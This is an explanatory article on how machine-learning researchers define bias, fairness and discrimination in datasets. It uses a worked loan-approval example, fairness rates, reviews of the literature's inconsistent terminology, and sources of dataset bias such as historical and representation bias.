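# Fairness, bias and discrimination in machine learning datasets: what the terms mean and how researchers define them

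## How models learn from a dataset, with a loan example

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research on computer models that learn from records of past cases and then help people decide new ones, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Weerts (2021), in *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes its central idea as treating people "without discrimination on the grounds of sensitive characteristics" such as age, sex or ethnic origin. The field grew fast, and researchers used its terms inconsistently. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, already complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". "Bias", "fairness" and "discrimination" are the worst cases, since each word covers several different faults, many of them in the data. To tell these faults apart, readers need to know what a dataset is and what a model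 does with it.

### The table

In most of this research, a dataset is a table in which each row is a person. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The other columns hold features, which are what the lender knew about the person beforehand. A typical example, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), lists 1,000 real loans from 1973 to 1975 with 20 features for each, including the loan's size, length and purpose, the borrower's savings and type of housing, and whether the borrower had a telephone landline. The label is "good" if the borrower kept to the contract and "bad" if not.

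The sample has 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. The people who drew it deliberately included a far larger share of bad loans than the bank really had, so 30% is not the bank's actual failure rate. The label also depends on how someone chose to define it, and it may be wrong. The textbook chapter *Classification* analyses a set of American credit records in which the unfavourable label goes to anyone who fell 90 days behind on at least one account, or who had a new debt-collection or public-record entry, which is not quite the same as failing to repay a particular loan.

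### From the table to a decision

A model is a rule that takes a person's features and returns a prediction of the label. A lender needs one because its table of past borrowers is always too small to rely on exact matches. With enough records, it could score a new applicant by the share of people with exactly the same features who repaid, and no other score would have a lower error by the usual measure. But twenty features with only two possible values each make more than a million combinations, and the German table has a thousand rows, so a new applicant will often match nobody in it and the model has to generalise from people who are only partly alike.

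Logistic regression is the plainest way to do this. The program gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. It begins with arbitrary weights, computes a number for each past borrower, and compares that number with the label, which is 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "defaulted". Then it shifts the weights a little so that the gaps shrink, and repeats. A simple way to measure a gap is to square it: a score of 0.9 for someone who repaid adds 0.01 to the total error, while the same 0.9 for a defaulter adds 0.81. (Logistic regression normally uses a slightly different penalty, but to the same effect: confident mistakes cost the most.)

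A program's accuracy on the borrowers it was trained on is weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones, so developers hold back some rows for testing. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, trained a logistic regression on 80% of the older and more widely used version of the German data and tested it on the other 20%. Its predictions matched the label 76% of the time. This is a modest result, because labeling every borrower good would be right about 70% of the time.

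Lenders also have stronger methods available. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Regulators and industry still use logistic models as the reference, and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, has long been the leading method. Pretrained models such as TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 now give the best average results. Their developers first train them on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. A lender then gives the model its own labelled table together with the new applicants, and the model returns predictions without changing its weights. All of these methods learn about a lender's own borrowers from whatever pattern connects features to labels in the lender's table, so the difference between them matters less for fairness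 than it might seem.

The model gives each applicant a score, and the lender approves those who score above a chosen threshold and refuses the rest. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* uses simulated applicants to show the trade-off. With a low threshold the bank lends to many people who default, and with a high one it turns away many who would have repaid. The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. In their example a repaid loan earns $300 and a default loses $700, so a loan is worth making only if the chance of repayment exceeds 70%. In the cost table of the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the older version of the German data, approving a bad customer is five times as costly as refusing a good one, which raises the break-even point to five in six, or about 83%. Two lenders with the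 same data and model can therefore make different decisions about the same person if their costs differ.

### Symbols and groups

Research papers use letters for these quantities. X stands for a person's features and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for "repaid" and Y = 0 for "defaulted". R is the score. Ŷ, pronounced "Y-hat", is the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If the threshold is t, then Ŷ = 1 whenever R is greater than t. G is the person's group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the same notation for its own loan example, except that it writes A for the group.

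G normally records a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as sex or race, for which the law or the researcher forbids or limits unequal treatment. For American lenders, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Many papers say "sensitive attribute" instead. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) notes that the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably, although a sensitive attribute need not be named in any law. For instance, the German data have a column for "foreign worker". No law protects that status as such, but Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) point out in *I think this is fair* that researchers sometimes treat it as sensitive because it can reveal race.

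A lender can leave a person's group, G, out of the features the model receives, X. Comparing the groups afterwards still requires knowing each person's group, which the records do not always show. Luo, Nakao and colleagues took each borrower's gender from a German Credit column that combines sex with marital status. According to the notes to the corrected version of the data, nobody can recover sex from that column, because single men have the same code as women who are not single.

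### Two hundred applicants

Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 from Group A and 100 from Group B. The model has scored them all and the lender has applied its threshold.

| | Group A, repaid | Group A, defaulted | Group B, repaid | Group B, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 48 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| Refused | 12 | 32 | 6 | 56 |
| All applicants | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

In everyday lending, nobody could fill in the second row of the table, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. The label is "observed only for accepted individuals", as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) puts it. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that the American company LendingClub issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications, so repayment is unknown for 86% of the total. The invented table instead represents a test on past borrowers. All 200 people received a loan, the lender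 knows how each loan ended, and "approved" and "refused" are the decisions the model would have made. Studies that use the German data work in the same way.

Five rates describe the table, and most of the arguments about fairness in later research depend on them. Each rate is a fraction, and the rates differ in which people they count in the numerator and the denominator.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, in this case repayment. It is written P(Y = 1 | G), where the bar means "given", and it describes the people and their labels, so the model doesn't affect it. The selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G), is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, and is calculated without the labels.

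The true positive rate is the share of people with a favourable label who receive the favourable decision, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G). In Group A, 60 people repaid and the lender approved 48 of them, so the rate is 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people with an unfavourable label who receive the favourable decision, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G). In Group A, 40 people defaulted and the lender approved 8 of them, so the rate is 20%.

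Precision is the share of favourable decisions that go to people whose label is favourable, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G). In Group A, the lender approved 56 people, of whom 48 repaid, so precision is 48/56. The true positive rate divides the same 48 by the 60 people who repaid. An applicant who is sure of repaying will care about the true positive rate, since it gives the chance of approval for people who repay, while a lender reviewing the loans it has already made will care about precision.

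| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60 of 100 = 60% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| Selection rate | 56 of 100 = 56% | 38 of 100 = 38% |
| True positive rate | 48 of 60 = 80% | 24 of 30 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 8 of 40 = 20% | 14 of 70 = 20% |
| Precision | 48 of 56 = 85.7% | 24 of 38 = 63.2% |

Developers most often quote accuracy, the share of all decisions that agree with the label. It is 80% in both groups, so it shows none of the differences in the table. The gap in precision, however, would affect the lender's profits. If a repaid loan earned $300 and a default cost $700, as in Wattenberg and colleagues' example, the lender would make $8,800 on its approvals in Group A and lose $2,600 on those in Group B.

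In practice, a lender can calculate only two of the five rates from its own records. The selection rate needs no labels, and precision needs labels only for people who got a loan. The other three rates depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. A second model can predict these missing labels, but the accuracy of the rates then depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

In the loan table, "positive" means the favourable outcome, repayment, and the favourable decision, approval. Much of the credit literature, including *Hidden Tails*, instead counts default as the positive outcome, because default is what a risk model is built to predict. A false positive is then an applicant who was refused but would have repaid, so the error harms the applicant. In the loan table, a false positive is a defaulter who got a loan. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion,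 but its own credit example describes the true positive rate under one convention and the false positive rate under the other. The choice of convention can also reverse a comparison between groups. With default as the positive outcome, precision is the share of refused applicants who defaulted, which is 32 of 44 (72.7%) in Group A and 56 of 62 (90.3%) in Group B. Group B, which has the lower precision in the loan table, now has the higher, although the lender's decisions are the same.

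### Biased, fair or discriminatory

Three people could read the loan table correctly and variously call the model biased, fair or discriminatory. An auditor at the bank might compare precision and call the model biased, meaning too generous to Group B, because 14 of the 38 people approved in Group B defaulted, against 8 of 56 in Group A. The model's developer might compare true positive rates and call it fair, because someone who repays has an 80% chance of approval in either group. An applicant from Group B might compare selection rates and call it discriminatory, meaning too harsh on Group B, because the lender approves 56 of every 100 applicants in Group A and 38 of every 100 in Group B.

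## How researchers use the words bias, fairness and discrimination

Researchers have never agreed on how the words bias, fairness and discrimination relate. One of the earliest definitions in computing combines all three ideas. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) reserves "bias" for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Its example is an automated credit adviser, which discriminates on reasonable grounds if it gives poor ratings to people who have often failed to pay their bills, but is biased if it does the same to people with ethnic surnames, because a surname has nothing to do with credit. A one-off glitch that lowers the rating of someone with an ethnic surname is unfair to that person, but it doesn't make the system biased, because it could have affected anyone.

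Under this definition, people must decide what is fair before they can call a model biased. "Discriminate" is used neutrally here to mean "tell apart", which a credit score must do with applicants to be useful. Friedman and Nissenbaum knew that people also use "bias" more loosely for any slant, such as a shopper's preference for undamaged fruit. Much of the later argument is about whether the word "bias" should itself imply a moral judgment.

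### Technical senses that carry no blame

Logistic regression normally adds a constant to the weighted sum of an applicant's features. Machine learning engineers call this constant the bias, and it shifts every applicant's total by the same amount. A programmer told to remove the bias from a model could therefore take this to mean deleting the constant.

In statistics, bias is the average error of an estimate. If a method produces an estimate g of some true quantity t, its bias is E(g) − t, where E means the average over many repeated samples. The error from a single unlucky sample does not count as bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also distinguishes random errors, which balance out on average, from bias, which distorts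 the result systematically. The German credit table deliberately includes a surplus of bad loans, so it would give a biased estimate of how often the bank's loans failed. This bias harms nobody and gives a model more defaults to learn from.

A biased estimate can have a smaller average squared error than an unbiased one. Suppose a lender has records on only ten borrowers from each of two groups, whose true base rates are 60% in Group A and 30% in Group B. The share of the ten who repaid is an unbiased estimate of a group's base rate, but it varies a lot from sample to sample. For Group B, its variance (the average squared distance from its own mean) is 0.3 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.021. The lender could instead use the midpoint between that share and 45%, the rate for all borrowers, which it knows from a larger source. This cuts the variance to a quarter, 0.00525, but Group B's estimate now averages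 37.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points too high. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so it falls from 0.021 to 0.00525 + 0.075² = 0.0109, or about half.

This is the bias-variance trade-off, and many statisticians would take the biased estimate. An applicant might disagree, because the lender has halved its error by consistently underrating one group and overrating the other. Group A's estimate now averages 52.5%, which is 7.5 points too low.

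In machine learning, bias can also mean inductive bias, the preference for some ways of generalising over others that a program needs in order to generalise from past borrowers. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than agreement with the data, a definition quoted in *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses*. Logistic regression, for example, has a bias towards weighted sums. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) explains that a model needs inductive bias because infinitely many functions fit any set of records perfectly, and most of them amount to memorising the records. Increasing inductive bias can reduce statistical bias. In the small mathematical model in *How to Shift Bias*, statistical bias falls to zero when the inductive bias towards the right answer is as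 strong as possible, and reaches its maximum when an equally strong inductive bias favours the wrong answer.

Data can also be biased in a neutral sense. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018) defines bias as any difference in distribution between a model's training data and its test data, whether or not the difference involves groups of people.

"Discrimination" also has a technical sense, in which it is desirable. In medical statistics, a risk score discriminates well if people who fall ill have higher scores than people who don't. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. The loan model's decisions can serve as a crude score with two values. Among pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who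 defaulted, both from the same group, the model approves only the one who repaid in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and treats both alike in 32%. The measure is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 in each group, and a medical statistician could say that the model discriminates equally well in Group A and Group B.

### From school tests to data mining

The idea of measuring unfairness with a formula is older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and people soon asked whether the tests these institutions relied on were breaking the law. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the attempts to answer with mathematics. (This is Margaret Mitchell; "Mitchell and colleagues" means Shira Mitchell's team.)

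T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased for a group if a formula used for all groups to predict later results from test scores was consistently too high or too low for that group's members. This is close to the statistician's sense of bias, applied group by group. Cleary added that the word might suggest "unfair", especially where the prediction was too low. She compared scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, with later grades at three colleges and found little evidence of racial bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get, though Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the grades may also be biased, and more so than the test.

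In 1966, Robert Guion, who studied hiring, defined unfair discrimination as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of getting it. He saw that this definition is hard to apply because an employer can observe afterwards whether someone succeeded, but never how likely they were to succeed.

Cleary's and Guion's definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions. In the loan table, 72 of the 94 approved borrowers repaid, so an approval amounts to predicting about a 77% chance of repayment. That is too low for Group A, where 86% of approved borrowers repaid, and too high for Group B, where 63% did. Refusals also underestimate repayment in Group A and overestimate it in Group B, so the model is biased against Group A in Cleary's sense. But people who repaid had an 80% chance of approval in either group. If actual repayment can stand in for the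 probability of repayment, there is no unfair discrimination under Guion's definition.

In the 1970s researchers shifted their focus from unfair tests to what makes a test fair. Robert Thorndike argued that fairness depends on how an institution uses the scores, so the same test could be fair in one college and unfair in another. He proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be equal across groups. The loan model approved 56 people in Group A, where 60 repaid, and 38 in Group B, where 30 repaid. The applicant who called the model discriminatory was in Group B, but by Thorndike's standard the model favours that group.

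Interest in such formulas peaked in 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject, and then research on them nearly stopped. Several researchers who had proposed or compared the formulas had concluded that choosing between them depended on values. Nancy Cole, who had proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, wrote in 2001 that the work had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness, and that the profession's views of fairness often clashed with the public's.

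Computer scientists took up the subject separately. In *Discrimination-aware Data Mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) searched past decisions for rules whose outcome changed sharply when a protected group was added to the rule. In one of their examples, the records class 25% of a city's applicants as bad risks, but 75% of its Black applicants. They measure the discrimination as the ratio of the two, which is 3. "Discrimination" here means a pattern in the records, whatever the reasons for the decisions.

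*A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) describes how "bias" gained another meaning in the following decade. The word first meant that decisions depended on a protected attribute. Once neural networks were analysing faces, researchers also began to use it when a model worked better on some groups than on others.

### Fairness in law, philosophy and mathematics

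"Fairness" also has several meanings. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) compared how several disciplines use the word, starting from their own fields, which include law, statistics and computer science. In political philosophy, a well-known test from John Rawls is whether people would choose an arrangement without knowing their own place in it. Lawyers also apply the word to procedure, meaning whether a person can see the evidence, challenge mistakes and have a say. Social scientists tend to look at institutions and the power relations within them.

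In mathematics, the classic fairness problem is how to divide a cake. One person cuts and the other chooses, and the result is fair because neither would rather have the other's piece. Engineers who divide network capacity often use "fair" to mean equal portions, or portions that match what each user asked for.

A refused applicant from Group B might have any of these complaints. For example, the lender may never have explained the refusal, which is unfair in the procedural sense. The loan table cannot show this, because it records only decisions and outcomes.

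Mulligan and colleagues suggest asking what a speaker takes to be the opposite of fairness. In American law the opposite is often discrimination, although judges disagree about whether a ban on discrimination forbids policies that consider race to remedy past racism. Some American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Mulligan and colleagues think the public dispute over whether COMPAS was fair became more bitter because people had not made clear how they were judging fairness.

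### Three reviews of loose usage

The best-known evidence that researchers use these words loosely comes from *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on software that processes language. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues searched the field's main archive for papers with the keywords "bias" or "fairness", followed the citations, and excluded papers about purely technical bias. They read the remaining 146 papers and sorted each one both by the harm that motivated it and by the harm its method measured or reduced. A paper could fall into several categories.

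| Concern | Papers with this motivation | Papers with a method for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair allocation of things such as credit or jobs | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotypes | 50 | 58 |
| Other unfavourable or missing representation of groups | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and language associated with a group | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The gap between papers' stated motivations and what they measured was widest for the kind of harm in the loan example. Many papers cited consequences such as biased sorting of job applications but then measured something else. About a third of papers (32%) gave no apparent moral reason for their work, and often cited concerns about the system's performance instead.

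Researchers also used the term "racial bias" for very different findings. They applied it when a model placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, when software that rates emotion scored a sentence differently depending on the name in it, and when filters for abusive language rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. Such a filter could silence Black writers even if no tweet mentioned Black people, so correcting the associations with names might not help them.

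More recently, Li and colleagues reviewed 415 papers from before February 2025 and found that the confusion had lasted. They sorted the papers by whether "bias" meant uneven performance across groups or predictions that depend on the group. At least 253 dealt with uneven performance and at least 246 with dependence, including some that dealt with both. These figures count papers by topic, and Li and colleagues use examples to show the confusion itself. "Dataset bias" means uneven performance in two of the papers they list and dependence in two others. Some papers on dependence cite the uneven accuracy of face recognition as their motivation.

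Unequal accuracy and unequal rates of positive predictions can occur separately, as Li and colleagues showed with artificial data. In one test, a model was 100% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for the other, but made positive predictions for a third of each group. In another, accuracy was 86% for both groups, but the share of positive predictions was 36% in one and 65% in the other.

Li and colleagues' attempt to clarify the terms still leaves an ambiguity. They describe dependence as a model using the protected attribute to make its predictions, but their formula tests only whether predictions are distributed differently across groups. A lender could leave group membership out of its model's features and still approve 56% of Group A and 38% of Group B, because the groups differ in other features that predict repayment. The model would be biased according to the formula, but seemingly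 not according to the description.

Dataset makers have the same trouble with "diversity". Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets presented as more diverse, found by searching abstracts for words beginning with "divers" or "bias". Only 52.9% of the datasets had an explicit justification for needing diverse data. "Diverse" could refer to weather, clothing, verbs or ethnic origin. Some makers conflated diversity with bias. In one example, researchers collected articles from diverse news publications to reduce "extractive bias", which is a tendency for summaries to copy sentences from the article and is unrelated to how people are treated.

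The 52.9% figure doesn't measure how many makers defined diversity, because a maker can explain why a dataset needs diversity without defining it. The documentation for 74.8% of the datasets also left out the limits of the collection method.

All three reviews depend on their authors' judgment of what counts as vague or confused, and all three teams were arguing for clearer terms. But the teams studied different material, and a few borderline papers cannot explain the gap between 30 motivations and 4 methods in Blodgett and colleagues' table.

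### Proposals for separating the words

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022), a survey of search engines and recommendation systems, uses "bias" as a descriptive term, without moral judgment, for any systematic deviation from an "intended ideal target". It uses "fairness" when judging how a system treats people.

A bias can relate to fairness in four ways. A credit score that is ten points too low for everyone in Group B is itself a fairness problem. Credit records that leave out informal loans can cause one. Mitchell and colleagues note that such loans were historically more common in immigrant communities, whose members then look as if they had repaid less than they did. A clerk who rounds every loan down to the nearest dollar introduces a bias that makes no difference to fairness. Finally, a lender might deliberately add a bias to improve fairness,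 for example by raising the scores of people with informal loans to make up for the missing records.

Mitchell and colleagues divide what people loosely call "biased data" into two parts. Statistical bias is a systematic difference between the data, or an estimate made from them, and the world as it is. (They add that statisticians, strictly speaking, apply the word "bias" to estimators, not data.) Societal bias is injustice in the world that even accurate data would record. Ekstrand and colleagues use the same division and describe societal bias as the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would be without illegitimate discrimination.

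Suppose a lender's records show that 30% of borrowers in Group B repaid their loans. The true figure is 36%, but clerks recorded some repaid loans as defaults. It would have been 50% if employers had not kept Group B out of steady jobs. The statistical bias is the 6-point gap between the recorded and true rates, and the societal bias is the 14-point gap between the true rate and 50%. An auditor can check the statistical bias against bank statements, but the societal bias depends on an argument about what would have happened if Group B had not been excluded, which nobody has observed. Correcting the records removes only the statistical bias. If the lender trained its model as though 50% had repaid, the data would be closer to what a just world would have produced but a less accurate record of actual repayments.

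Statistical and societal bias often occur together. If police arrest people of one race more readily for the same acts, arrest records are a poor measure of crime, which is a statistical bias with a social cause. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of crime would carry societal bias, partly because of what the law defines as a crime.

Other proposals use "bias" as the general term and add an adjective for each kind. Hellström and colleagues list the biases that can arise at each step of building a model, and coin terms for those without a name. "Specification bias", for instance, covers the choice of features and label, including the invention of a concept such as "creditworthiness". They conclude that these biases may or may not make the finished model socially biased, and that some of them help. Schwartz and colleagues, writing for NIST, divide bias into systemic bias,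 statistical and computational bias, and human bias. Systemic bias comes from ordinary institutional practices that favour some groups, and doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguish "desired" from "unwanted" bias. Their report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) treats some bias as necessary for a system to do its job, as Tom Mitchell did. The guide *ISO 24027 Explained* paraphrases the report's definition of bias as a systematic disparity in treatment, judgment or outcomes. Schwartz and colleagues quote a more general ISO definition of bias as the degree to which "a reference value deviates from the truth". Under the disparity definition, the loan model is biased whenever it treats the groups differently, even if all its predictions are true.

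Here is how the five vocabularies would describe two faults in a lender's data.

| | Group B repays less because of past injustice, and the data record this accurately | The sample contains too many defaulted loans |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Societal bias | Statistical bias |
| Ekstrand and colleagues | Societal bias; whether it is unfair is a separate judgment | Statistical bias; whether it is unfair is a separate judgment |
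| Hellström and colleagues | Historical bias | Sampling bias |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Systemic bias | Statistical and computational bias |
| ISO/IEC | Societal bias, listed under human cognitive biases | Non-representative sampling, listed under data bias |

The vocabularies mostly agree on what sampling bias is, but they classify societal bias differently. ISO/IEC groups it with confirmation bias and other errors of thinking, while Schwartz and colleagues group it with the practices of institutions and keep human bias separate. A bank that followed the ISO/IEC list might decide to train its staff to think more carefully, but this would not change an unfair lending policy that everyone was already following correctly.

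### Objections to a neutral "bias"

Ekstrand and colleagues' neutral definition depends on an "intended ideal target", which somebody has to choose. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. A report without an old bankruptcy is biased if the target is the person's full history, but not if the target is the record that lawmakers think a lender should see. More careful measurement can't settle which target to use. Blodgett and colleagues argue more generally that analysing bias is "an inherently normative process", because it treats some of a system's behaviour as good and some as harmful.

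There is still a good argument for using "bias" neutrally. Once people have named a target, the size of the deviation from it is a matter of fact, so they can agree on it even if they disagree about what is fair. This argument works for the 6 points of clerical error in Group B's records, but much less well for the 14 points of societal bias, because nobody can calculate those without first deciding which parts of the past were unjust.

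There is also a practical argument for keeping the older sense of "bias". Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, complain that current research often concentrates on fairness and overlooks the errors that cause bias. They list more than forty possible sources of bias, and a developer could look for many of them without settling any moral question.

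Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, think the word "bias" is itself a problem. When researchers describe a social problem as bias in a dataset, they make it sound like a defect that better data would fix. Miceli and colleagues want researchers to ask who commissioned the data, under what conditions people labelled them, and whose view of the world the categories express. "Studying up" means examining powerful people and companies instead of the people they make decisions about. *Studying up*, an earlier paper on algorithmic fairness, called for the field to reorganise around questions of power.

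In the loan example, the lender chose the interest rate, decided what counts as a default and owns the records. Even a perfectly accurate and representative table would not change any of this. Mitchell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but still use the word "bias". They write that we cannot use fairness formulas to judge whether the available decisions are acceptable. A lender that only approves or refuses loans could also offer longer loans at lower interest, which some of the people who defaulted might have repaid.

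Other researchers who care about power still use the word "bias". *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) asks researchers to define the bias they are studying and explain how it relates to other kinds. It recommends that researchers who cannot work with the people affected write a "data biography" of who collected the data, who owns them and why they exist. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) discusses a case where fixing a bias conflicts with limiting power. Collecting more data about a group that is missing from a dataset can fix the bias, but it also makes the group's members easier to identify, which they may not want if the people using the data treat them unjustly.

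Measuring bias can also help expose unequal power. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), researchers built models to detect gender bias in language and talked to information and heritage professionals about what the models could and could not find. They meant the models to start that conversation and draw attention to unequal power between genders, and did not present them as a technical fix.

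## Ways in which a dataset can be biased

However people define "bias", they need to know what is wrong with a dataset before they can repair it. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine two colleagues whose models both disadvantage women. One trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves because the original data had too few. The other trains a model to choose laboratory technicians, using résumés and people's ratings of the candidates, and finds that it rarely recommends women. He also adds more women to the data, but the model doesn't improve, because the ratings it learns from record the raters' opinions rather than the candidates' ability, and more ratings of the same kind repeat those opinions.

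Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm instead of using the single phrase "biased data". Historical bias exists in the world before anyone collects data. Representation bias comes from choices about whose records to collect, and measurement bias from choices about what to record about them. The other four arise later. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for groups that need different ones. Learning bias comes from training methods that reduce accuracy on rare cases in pursuit of another goal, such as a smaller model. Evaluation bias comes from testing a model on data unlike the people it will be used on. Deployment bias comes from using a model for something it wasn't built for, as when courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set sentence lengths.

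They also use symbols to describe how a dataset is made. A sampling function, s, picks some people out of a population. Two measuring functions, r and t, then turn each person's real circumstances into features and their real outcome into a label. Collecting more rows changes only s, so any fault in r or t also affects the new rows.

### An unjust world, recorded accurately

Historical bias is what the previous section called societal bias. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, uses image search as an example. In 2018, women ran 5% of the 500 largest American companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate but would also have reinforced a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women.

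An analyst cannot detect this bias by applying a formula to the dataset alone. If women make up 5% of the managers in a dataset, the analyst has to argue for a target, such as 50% or the share of women among all managers, before measuring how far the dataset is from it.

One possible fix is to sample unevenly on purpose. Suppose the repayment labels in the loan table are correct, and Group B's base rate is 30% only because employers have shut its members out of steady jobs. If the lender counts each loan that Group B repaid as 3.5 loans, the data has 105 repaid loans and 70 defaults for Group B, and the group's base rate rises to 60%, the same as Group A's. A model trained on these weighted records would predict a repayment rate for Group B about twice the real one. This policy may be defensible, but somebody has to pay for the extra defaults, and some borrowers who default may be worse off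 than if the lender had refused them.

The lender may also have helped cause the outcomes it records. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that approves loans with a new model but still sets interest rates with an old one. If the old model sets higher rates for Group B, some members will default because the higher rate makes their loans harder to repay. The records of these defaults will be accurate, but the new model will learn from them to refuse similar people. Fawkes and colleagues call decisions like setting the interest rate "extra-classificatory policies", meaning policies outside the new model's yes-or-no decision. To measure the effect, the bank would have to estimate how many more borrowers would repay at the lower rate. The remedy is to change the interest rate, which doesn't require changing the dataset.

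### Missing and rare groups

Representation bias can arise in three ways. The makers of a dataset may collect it in one place or decade and use it in another. They may reach some people more easily than others. For example, collecting data through smartphone apps misses many older and poorer people. Or a group may be so rare that even a perfect sample contains few of its members. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, is a well-known example of the second problem. About 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India.

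*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far groups' shares of a dataset differ from their shares of the population. For each group a, let D(a) be its share of the dataset and P(a) its share of the population. The divergence is the sum over all groups of D(a) × ln(D(a) / P(a)), where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the two shares match for every group, and positive otherwise.

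Suppose a lender's applicants are split evenly between Group A and Group B, but 90% of its records come from Group A. Group A contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.529 and Group B contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = −0.161, so the divergence is 0.368. If 60% of the records came from Group A, the divergence would be only 0.020.

The divergence can be low even when a dataset has a serious gap. If Group B makes up 5% of the population and is missing from the dataset, the divergence is ln(1 / 0.95), or 0.051. That is slightly less than the 0.057 for a dataset where Group B has a third of the records when it should have half. An auditor concerned about missing groups can swap D and P in the formula, which makes the result infinite whenever a group is absent.

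Even when the divergence is zero, a dataset can give less accurate estimates for a small group, as Suresh and Guttag point out. If Group B is 5% of the population, a perfect sample of 1,000 borrowers includes only 50 people from Group B. If their base rate is 30%, the lender's estimate of it will typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points. For the 950 people in Group A, whose base rate is 60%, the typical error is about 1.6 points. To close this gap, the lender would have to sample Group B more heavily, which would raise the divergence.

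Any measure of a dataset's bias depends on what the dataset is supposed to match. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) distinguishes three ideals of diversity. An egalitarian ideal calls for equal numbers from each group, and a representative ideal calls for the same shares as in some reference population. A "normic" ideal gives more room to people whom a dominant group has historically excluded. Zhang and colleagues calculate a divergence of 0.16 between the occupations in WinoBias, a set of test sentences about people at work, and those of American workers. But the creators of WinoBias deliberately used each of 40 occupations equally often so that common jobs would not dominate the test, and this mix of occupations fully meets the egalitarian ideal.

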